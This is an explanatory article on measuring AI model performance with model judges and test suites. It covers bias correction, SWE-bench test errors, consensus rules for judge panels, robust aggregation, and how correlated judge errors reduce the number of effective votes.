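In the worked example, suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs and people label another 200, 100 of them correct and 100 wrong. The raw score of 42% has a 95% interval of about 3 points either side, which covers sampling error but not the judge's bias. The corrected score of 40% has an interval of 6.5 points either side. Having the judge grade an unlimited number of outputs would narrow that only to 5.3 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

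How those labels are divided between wrong and correct outputs makes some difference. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 of each, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In the worked example, that means about 116 wrong outputs and 84 correct ones, because most of the model's outputs are wrong.

An evaluator with 200 labels could also ignore the judge, label 200 random outputs from the model and report the share that are correct. The interval would be 6.8 points either side, barely wider than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs to exceed about 85% on both for the correction to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate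 enough on an easier benchmark.

Newer estimators use the labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average verdict over many outputs and adjusts it by the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a labelled sample from the same model. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With 200 random labels and 1,000 further judge verdicts, PPI++ narrows the interval in the worked example to about 4.7 points either side. The newer methods help most when the judge is poor. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the classic correction's intervals were roughly ten times wider than those of the newer methods.

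Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the evaluated model's score, no unbiased method can use the judge to cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with right/wrong verdicts, the reduction exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B, and it was often far smaller. When a Llama judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts on MMLU, the reduction also slightly exceeded half for Llama-3 70B, which was only a little less accurate than the judge. The proof assumes random sampling and a grading task about as hard as the original one. A judge can reduce the number of labels further when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which may be the case when the judge has a good reference answer.

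### When error rates differ between models

Lee and colleagues show that evaluators can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for models with different success rates, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across models. They may not stay the same, because model judges have known biases. Dorner and colleagues cite studies in which judges preferred longer answers and answers containing lists, regardless of quality, and rated their own outputs more favourably than those of other models. If one model writes longer answers than another, or comes from the judge's own family, the judge may accept more of its wrong answers.

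When a judge compares two answers, their order also affects its choice. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred whichever answer came second. In a test with a Llama judge, choosing comparisons more cleverly without correcting for order bias raised the share of the best models found only from 0.50 to 0.51. Correcting the bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82. Showing each pair in both orders gives both answers the same advantage, but it doesn't correct for biases related to length or model family.

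Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Suppose two models each succeed on 40% of items. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.9 for Model A and 0.8 for Model B, whose wrong answers are longer and more persuasive. The observed scores are 42% and 48%. If the evaluator corrects both with Model A's error rates, they become 40% and 47.5%, so the false gap grows from 6 points to 7.5.

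*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. It appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, and 33.0 points less accurate after the shared correction, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly showed Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

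Checking J for each model would have revealed the problem in biology, but this check is not always enough. On maths questions, the two models performed almost equally well, and the judge's J did not differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval again excluded zero. Separate labels for each model are therefore safer when two models are close, although they remove much of the saving from using a judge.

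If the error rates really are the same for every model, the evaluator may not need to correct for them when ranking the models. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with equal error rates, a judge giving only right/wrong verdicts ranks models correctly, given enough data, as long as it is better than chance. This no longer holds with three or more grades, because different patterns of judge error can fit the same grades and imply different rankings. A finer scale also may not add much information. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 graded on a ten-point scale, but its grades separated only three levels of human-judged quality.

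### Simple and elaborate judges

If a judge makes too many errors, an evaluator may try to improve its instructions. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of doing this against expert grades. The judges graded school essays, answers to biology questions, attempts by agents to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the task and the full rubric, did best. It reduced the average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria and having software rewrite the prompt both did worse than the single prompt.

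The study supports starting with one clear rubric, but it does not show that elaborate methods never help. The researchers tuned the weighted criteria and the software-written prompts on synthetic examples, and report that some of the optimised prompts may have fitted those examples too closely. Their baselines, small open models and GPT-4.1 nano, were also fairly weak.

The best judges matched or beat human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. The comparison used only three graders for the essays and three for the biology questions, and none were experts, so it provides little evidence about whether a judge can replace an expert. Results for one subject also may not carry over to another. Microsoft's GPT-4o harm scorer, which rates severity from 0 to 1, differed from human ratings by 0.16 on average for violence and by 0.34 for software exploits.

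On the violence set, a Microsoft content filter gave the same ratings on every run, while GPT-4o's varied slightly. But the filter's average error against the human ratings was 0.24, which was higher than GPT-4o's.

### Errors in test suites

Test suites avoid the biases of model judges, but they also make both kinds of error. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for false accepts in SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks from the same source). They had GPT-4o write additional tests, then ran them on the original developers' repair and on agents' repairs that had already passed. When an agent's repair behaved differently from the developers' repair, two of the researchers examined the tests and code by hand.

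One task asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both inputs had gaps, so a repair that crashed when only one input had gaps still passed. Yu and colleagues also fixed the software that reads the test logs, which had misread some test names. With the new tests and the corrected log reader, they found 345 wrong repairs that had passed, 169 of them in Verified.

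The effect on scores was modest but enough to change rankings. On Verified, the leading agent lost credit for seven repairs, which lowered its score from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied it with the agent that had been second. Of the 45 entries on that leaderboard, 11 (24.4%) changed rank, as did 18 of 44 (40.9%) on Lite. Many entries were only a point or so apart, so a few false accepts could reorder them.

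*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) found mainly the opposite error in the same benchmark. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the task never specified. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any repair that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention, and another 5.1% had other faults.

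The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. As with WebArena, the two findings are compatible, since Yu and colleagues examined only repairs that had passed, while OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. Neither study gives a sensitivity or specificity for the whole test suite.

False rejects can also favour a model that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter name from the software's release notes. The tests required that name, but the task did not clearly ask for it. A model that did not remember the name could write a working repair and still fail the tests.

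These faults remained despite careful screening. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* says the company created that benchmark partly because the original tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. Three experts had reviewed every problem. After the 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Human reviewers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for a review led by AI agents.

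## Combining the verdicts of several scorers

An evaluator can reduce scoring errors by using several scorers, but how much this helps depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. If three equally accurate graders each report a success rate of 42% on the same outputs, different rules can give a combined rate of 29%, 41% or 56%.

### Separate scores or one verdict

Scores that measure different things should be reported separately. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* gives an example of an Inspect scorer that checks whether an answer contains "Paris" and whether it stays within 50 words. Suppose Model A is correct on 90% of items and concise on 50%, while Model B is correct on 50% and concise on 90%. Both average 70%, though most users would want Model A. Inspect can keep the two scores separate, each with its own average and standard error.

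Averaging scores for different properties lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a tool that combines several scores using a formula. Its example averages a score for a person's name with a score for their email address, so an output with the right name and the wrong address earns 0.5. Taking the minimum instead would give it 0. Either formula can be right, depending on whether the evaluator considers the second property a requirement or a bonus.

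Merging verdicts makes more sense when the scorers judge the same thing, for example when three model judges compare an answer with the same reference. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the evaluator needs a rule to settle the verdict. If the evaluator also keeps the individual votes, someone else can apply a different rule later.

### Consensus rules

The table lists the usual rules. The last column shows the result of each rule when three judges score an output 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 and the pass mark is 0.5.

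| Rule | How it decides | Result for 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | A verdict needs more than half of the panel | Fail |
| Plurality | The most common verdict wins, even with half the votes or fewer | Fail |
| Unanimity | The output passes only if every judge passes it | Fail |
| Any | The output passes if at least one judge passes it | Pass |
| Mean with threshold | The average score must reach the pass mark | Pass (0.57) |
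| Median with threshold | The middle score must reach the pass mark | Fail (0.4) |
| Weighted vote | More reliable judges get more votes | Pass only if the first judge outweighs the other two |

Majority and plurality differ when there are more than two possible grades or when some votes are missing. If four judges vote "correct", "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect", plurality gives "correct", but no grade has a majority.

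The mean depends on how high or low each score is, so one very high score can outweigh two slightly low ones. With pass/fail verdicts, it works like a vote. The mean of three such verdicts can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a threshold of 0.5 requires at least two passes and a threshold of 0.7 requires all three.

### Three graders with independent errors

Suppose a model truly succeeds on 40% of 10,000 items, and three graders each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Their errors are independent, so when one grader misjudges an output, the others are no more likely to misjudge it. Each grader alone passes 42% of the outputs, like the scorer in the previous section.

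All three graders accept a correct output with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, because any one of the three could be the grader who rejects it. A majority therefore accepts 97.2% of correct outputs. For a wrong output, each grader's chance of accepting is 0.1, so the corresponding sum is 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028. The majority score is

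0.4 × 0.972 + 0.6 × 0.028 = 0.406, or 41%.

Under unanimity, the panel accepts 72.9% of correct outputs and 0.1% of wrong ones, so it accepts 0.4 × 0.729 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.292, or 29%, of all outputs. Under the any rule, it rejects an output only if all three graders reject it, so it accepts 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of correct outputs and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of wrong ones. That is 0.4 × 0.999 + 0.6 × 0.271 = 0.562, or 56%, of all outputs.

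| Rule | Correct outputs accepted (of 4,000) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 6,000) | Reported score | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 3,600 | 600 | 42% | 1,000 |
| Majority | 3,888 | 168 | 41% | 280 |
| Unanimity | 2,916 | 6 | 29% | 1,090 |
| Any | 3,996 | 1,626 | 56% | 1,630 |

The majority score is only one point closer to the truth than a single grader's, but the panel makes 72% fewer mistakes on individual items. Averaging the three graders' scores, without first taking a majority vote on each item, would leave the result at 42%, because all three have the same bias. The majority vote improves the score more when the model is weak. If true success were 10%, one grader would report 18% and the majority 12%.

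Unanimity and the any rule both make more mistakes than one grader, and they also shrink the measured gap between models more. A true gap of 10 points between two models appears as 9.4 points under majority, 8 with one grader, and 7.3 under unanimity or the any rule.

An evaluator can treat the panel as one scorer and apply the correction from the previous section. With the unanimous panel's sensitivity of 0.729 and specificity of 0.999, the correction turns 29.2% back into 40%. The evaluator should measure these rates by comparing the panel's combined verdicts with human labels. Calculating them from each grader's separate rates, as here, works only if the graders' errors are independent, which is rarely true of language models.

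### Matching the rule to the claim

Requiring every grader to agree is appropriate when a claim of success must not be overstated. In the example, only 6 of the 2,922 outputs that passed were wrong, so a reader can trust almost every reported success. However, the panel also rejects over a quarter of the correct outputs. With six such graders, it would reject almost half, because only 0.9⁶, or 53%, would pass. A unanimous score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the size of the panel.

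In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested unanimous juries on database queries written by language models. They formed all 63 possible juries of one to six members from the six open models that wrote the best queries, and had the juries judge 492 queries. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten databases. Small unanimous juries of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries while passing many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the jury. Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimity because a wrong query can corrupt an analysis without anyone noticing, whereas a rejected query goes to a person for review.

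The "any" rule suits a search for rare failures. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 replies are harmful, and the same three graders look for harm. If one flag is enough, the panel catches practically all 100 and also flags about 2,683 harmless replies, so people read fewer than 2,800 replies instead of 10,000. If all three graders had to agree, the panel would flag only 83 replies and miss 27 of the harmful ones.

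However, the any rule is a bad way to estimate how common the failures are, because it would give a harm rate of 28% when the true rate is 1%. Even the majority rule would give 3.7%. The evaluator should report the rate that remains after people review the flagged replies.

Requiring all scorers to agree on a success undercounts successes, so it is cautious for a claim that a model can repair software. The cautious choice for a claim that a model cannot help build a weapon is the any rule, which counts an attempt as a success if at least one scorer passes it.

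### What harnesses do with ties and missing votes

These rules assume that every judge returns a verdict, but some replies are unreadable, and harnesses handle them differently. In Inspect, according to UK AISI, a grade wins only if more than half of the full panel returns it. A judge with no readable grade doesn't get a vote, but the number of votes needed stays the same. If one of three judges fails, the item is scored only if the other two agree. Inspect previously used plurality, which is still available, so results from an older version may follow a different rule.

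MLflow, an open-source toolkit for machine learning, has a function called `majority_vote` that picks the most common label, even if no label has a majority. It breaks ties alphabetically, so the choice of label names can change the score. A tie between "pass" and "fail" becomes "fail", but a tie between "correct" and "incorrect" becomes "correct".

Microsoft's *Grader* describes a tool that averages the scores from a panel of judges by default and passes an output that scores 0.5 or above. The tool drops any judge that fails and uses the remaining scores, even if only one is left. OpenAI's tool has no built-in rule for combining scores, so the evaluator writes a formula. OpenAI uses these combined scores only as a training signal in reinforcement fine-tuning, and is retiring its graders.

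| Tool | Rules | Missing verdict | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Majority by default; plurality and others available | The judge loses its vote, but the threshold stays the same | Unscored |
| MLflow | Plurality, mean, minimum, maximum, all, any | Error, with no combined verdict | Alphabetical order |
| Microsoft panel grader | Mean by default; median, minimum and majority available | The remaining judges decide | The majority rule falls back to the mean |
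| OpenAI multi-grader | A formula from the evaluator | A model judge's non-numeric reply counts as zero | Depends on the formula |

Suppose one of three yes/no judges returns an unreadable reply, one votes to pass the output and the third votes to fail it. Inspect leaves the item unscored, and MLflow raises an error. Microsoft's tool averages the two remaining votes to 0.5, which counts as a pass. An averaging formula in OpenAI's tool would give 1/3.

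If each judge fails on 3.4% of outputs, and the failures are independent, about 10% of items will lose at least one of three votes. Dropping failed judges keeps every item in the average, but the number of judges then varies between items. Inspect's rule is safer for a reported result, provided the evaluator also reports the number of unscored items.

### The first panels of small judges

The idea of replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller ones goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). The panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, each from a different company. For questions with a reference answer, each judge voted "correct" or "incorrect" and the panel took the majority verdict. For open-ended chat, the panel averaged scores from 1 to 5, because three judges often gave no clear majority.

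Verga and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on three question-answering datasets, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

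The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at less than a seventh of the cost. It beat its best member by much smaller margins on two datasets (0.014 and 0.004), and on the third, HotpotQA, Haiku alone did better than the panel. The main practical benefit is that the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which judge is best for a dataset.

GPT-4's weak result also came partly from its prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, so the panel's advantage would be smaller against a better-prompted judge.

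The evidence on bias is stronger. On a set of questions that required several searches, the gaps between the panel's accuracy figures and the human figures were similar across models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 when GPT-3.5 judged alone. A judge that overrates every model equally distorts a ranking less than one that overrates only some. When GPT-4 judged chat replies, it ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while users had ranked that version fourth. On that test, the panel's ranking was closer to the users' ranking than any single judge's was.

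These judges are now old, and Verga and colleagues did not test the panel on mathematics or reasoning. Evaluators now also build panels from the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research group, used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the work in about 7,500 code changes. Each judge saw one change at a time, so it could not tell whether the code came from elsewhere or had already been counted in an earlier change. Voting could not fix this because all three judges lacked the same information, so Epoch AI used a separate rule to remove six such changes.

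### When one judge fails badly

Averaging works well when the judges make small errors in both directions. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, studied what happens when a judge sometimes fails completely, for example by giving every output the top score or by returning a reply that the software reads as zero. Suppose one judge in a panel of N fails on a share α of outputs, and its average score when it fails is μ instead of the true score y. The panel's average then shifts by

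α × (μ − y) / N

Acharya and colleagues prove that one corrupted judge can shift the average without limit, whatever the size of the panel. Adding judges makes the shift smaller, but a large enough μ can offset this.

The proof allows scores outside the rating scale. If two judges give 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 and a third returns 400, the average is about 135. If the harness rejects scores outside the scale, one judge in three can shift the average by at most 4/3 of a point, which is still a large error on this scale.

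Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median. When judges rate several qualities at once, each judge's ratings form a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Suppose an output deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both accuracy and clarity, and a faulty judge gives it 0 and 5. Each score is possible on its own, but together they put the judge far from the others, so its ratings count for less. If each judge gives only one rating per output, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

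The researchers tested this on three datasets with 13 open models as judges, replacing up to half of the individual judgements with bad ones. The benefit depended on the kind of failure:

- When 30% of judgements consisted of random minimum and maximum scores, a panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. Mistral Large 3, a single judge with about 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel, had an error of 1.55.
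- When 40% of judgements were far off the scale, the error was about 9.2 with the geometric median and 4,951 with the average. The ratings ran from 0 to 4, so both results were useless.
- When the bad judgements were zeros or reversed scores, the two methods performed about equally well.
- With no added failures, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's, and typically about 1% higher.

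Real failures were much rarer than most of the simulated ones. The software could not read 0.59% of replies on one dataset and 3.38% on another, where the smallest judge's failure rate was 33%. It recorded these failures as zeros. A harness can avoid this error by treating unreadable replies as missing votes, without a new formula for combining scores. The median is still a simple protection against judges that return readable but absurd scores, although with three judges, two that fail together can outweigh the third.

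Majority voting gives similar protection for yes/no verdicts, but does not remove the bias completely. If one of the three graders in the earlier example starts accepting every output, an output needs only one of the other two votes to pass. The majority then accepts 99% of correct outputs and 19% of wrong ones, and the reported score rises from 41% to 51%, compared with 100% under the any rule.

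### All the judges or only the best

A panel can also do worse than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, with independent errors, a simple majority is right only 79% of the time. The evaluator can either drop the weak judges or give them less weight. If a judge's accuracy is a, and its errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the best weight is

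log(a / (1 − a))

This gives the strong judge a weight of 2.2 and each weak one a weight of 0.4, so the strong judge's vote always decides the result. A judge that is right half the time gets zero weight. One that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, which reverses its votes and makes it as useful as a judge that is right 70% of the time.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared full panels of judges with the few most accurate judges on four benchmarks where a judge picks the better of two answers. On JudgeBench, a simple majority vote of all 38 judges was right on 70.4% of pairs. Weighting the votes raised this to 73.9%, but the three best judges alone reached 80.3%, so dropping the weaker judges was better for a plain verdict.

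The result reversed when Li used the votes to estimate the probability that an answer was the better one. Li calibrated these estimates by adjusting the panel's stated confidence to match how often it was right on labelled examples. The results were measured by log-loss, a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes. After calibration, the full panel had a log-loss of 0.006 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.013 for the five best judges. It also beat the best three and best five on the other three benchmarks. Weak judges still help because their disagreement can show which items are difficult.

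The mathematical argument is sound if the evaluator knows how reliable each judge is, because extra information cannot make the best possible prediction worse. The experimental results are harder to believe. Calibrating the simple majority vote with a three-parameter curve raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. Adjusting a panel's confidence should not normally improve accuracy that much. It could if the better answer always had the same label in the data, because the fitted curve could then predict that label regardless of the votes.

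Until someone reproduces the result, the evidence better supports using a few accurate judges from different developers when an evaluator needs yes/no verdicts. If weaker judges have already graded the outputs, the evaluator can keep their votes in the log with little extra effort and use them for calibration later.

### Adding a stricter scorer

The judges on a panel all have the same task, but evaluators sometimes add a scorer with a higher standard and count an output only if it passes both. Because this requires unanimity, adding the second scorer can lower the score but never raise it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how much a score can fall. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a software project.

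METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project without being told whether a person or a model had written it. For the main result, METR counted a patch as a success only if it passed the benchmark's tests and a maintainer accepted it.

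Maintainers can be wrong too, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided every model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. On average, scores from the tests were 35 points higher than scores from the maintainers before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it. These gaps imply average scores of roughly 58% from the tests, 23% from the maintainers before adjustment and 34% from the maintainers after it.

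Dividing by 68% is the same correction as in the previous section, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch and that they reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The 68% comes from 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%. Over that range, the adjusted gap would be about 15 to 29 points, so the tests still give clearly higher scores.

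METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Maintainers checked 31 such patches covering 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. The sample was not random, and OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in many of the benchmark's hardest problems, so the assumption may be less accurate for those problems.

The gap ranged across projects from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. It also affects claims about how long a task an agent can complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing over time, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when it included only models that had led the field at release.

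For METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed agents' work on 18 larger tasks and similarly found that working code often needed more tests, better formatting or other repairs before a project could use it. The 2026 study is more convincing because it used real maintainers, 95 tasks and five models, and measured how inconsistent the reviewers were.

Neither study shows that the agents could not write acceptable patches. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

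The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and these were false accepts by the tests. Other rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The test results were correct for this second group, but the maintainers applied an additional standard. An evaluator with both kinds of verdict can report the share of patches that pass the tests, the share that reviewers also consider functionally correct, and the share that they would accept.

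## Checking whether several scorers are independent

In the previous section's example, a majority of three graders made 72% fewer mistakes than one grader because their errors were independent. Language models often misjudge the same outputs, so a panel of model judges usually reduces mistakes by much less. With a labelled sample, an evaluator can measure how much the judges' errors overlap and estimate how many independent votes the panel is equivalent to.

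### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version for a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of error approaches zero. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among nine is right 90% of the time and a majority vote among 25 is right 98% of the time.

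Both conditions can fail. Weak voters can make a majority vote less accurate, as in the previous section, and *Jury Theorems* by Dietrich and Spiekermann explains that in the worst case a very large group does no better than a coin toss. Independence is harder to achieve, because voters who never communicate can still be misled by the same evidence. Model judges read the same output, usually follow the same instructions, and have similar training data.

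Suppose 90% of items are straightforward and each judge is right on 90% of them. The other 10% are misleading, and each judge is right on only 20% of those. If the judges' errors are otherwise independent, one judge is right 83% of the time and a majority vote of three is right 89% of the time. Adding more judges doesn't raise accuracy much above 90%, because most judges get the misleading items wrong.

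A majority vote can be less accurate than each of its members. Suppose three graders each misjudge 10 of 100 outputs. If no two misjudge the same output, the majority is always right, and if all three misjudge the same 10, it is wrong on those 10. But if each pair of graders misjudges five outputs that the third gets right, the majority is wrong on 15.

### Effective votes

To measure the overlap between two judges, an evaluator can calculate the correlation of their errors, known as the phi coefficient. If the judges' error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share b of the items, then

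φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 9%. If both are wrong on 17%, the correlation between their errors, φ, is (0.17 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.38. Judges that always err together have a φ of 1.

For a panel of k judges with an average φ across all pairs, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

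The formula comes from survey statistics. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of one judge. For n independent judges, the factor would be 1/n. Setting the two factors equal and solving gives n.

The next table uses a φ of 0.391, the average that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found for nine language models.

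| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

The effective number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/φ, where φ is the correlation between judges, so adding 91 judges with the same correlation to a panel of nine would add only a third of a vote.

A panel worth fewer effective votes can still have a more accurate majority. In the example where each pair of graders shares five errors, φ is 0.44, the panel is worth 1.6 votes, and its majority makes 15 mistakes. Three graders with identical errors are worth one vote, but their majority makes 10 mistakes. An evaluator should therefore also measure the majority's accuracy directly.

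### Nine judges from seven developers

Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B and models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of two such datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and another 1,000 from AlphaNLI, where the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. 100 people had labeled each of these items, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Kohli also used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

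To estimate how well an independent panel would do, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label, for each correct label. Kohli calculated these rates separately for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot, so the estimate allowed for some items being harder than others. For each item, a simulation then used the rates to draw each judge's vote independently at random and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times.

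| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The real panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the simulated one. The best single judge beat the panel on three datasets and trailed it by two items in 1,000 on the fourth.

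Unanimous verdicts were also wrong more often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. That is an accuracy of 90.9%, compared with about 99.98% expected with independent errors.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' replies barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%. Using judges from different developers helped only slightly. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

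Weighting the votes did not help much either. Giving more weight to accurate judges, with accuracy measured against the correct labels, raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. A third method, which based the weights on the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

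### How well the finding holds up

Comparing the panel with the best judge relies on hindsight, because an evaluator learns which judge is best only after labelling some items. The average judge was right on 67.5% of MNLI items, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. Choosing a judge by its results on another dataset is also risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI by a wide margin but was right on only 68.3% of MNLI items, fewer than the panel. With a panel like the one Verga and colleagues tested, an evaluator doesn't have to choose a single judge.

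The labels are a more serious weakness. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and a judge counts as wrong even if a large minority of people chose the same label. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the human labels supported the panel's answer. Some of these "errors" are therefore defensible readings, and a score of 94% was probably never achievable. Using 94% as the ceiling also understates the share of the gap that weighting closes.

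But disputed labels do not explain the whole result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, whose labels do not depend on annotator votes, it was worth fewer than two.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the share of judges giving each label with the share of people giving it, instead of choosing a single correct label. It used the same three language datasets. A panel of 32 models matched the human shares about as closely as two to four randomly drawn human labels would. When errors were counted against a single label, the 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges were worth.

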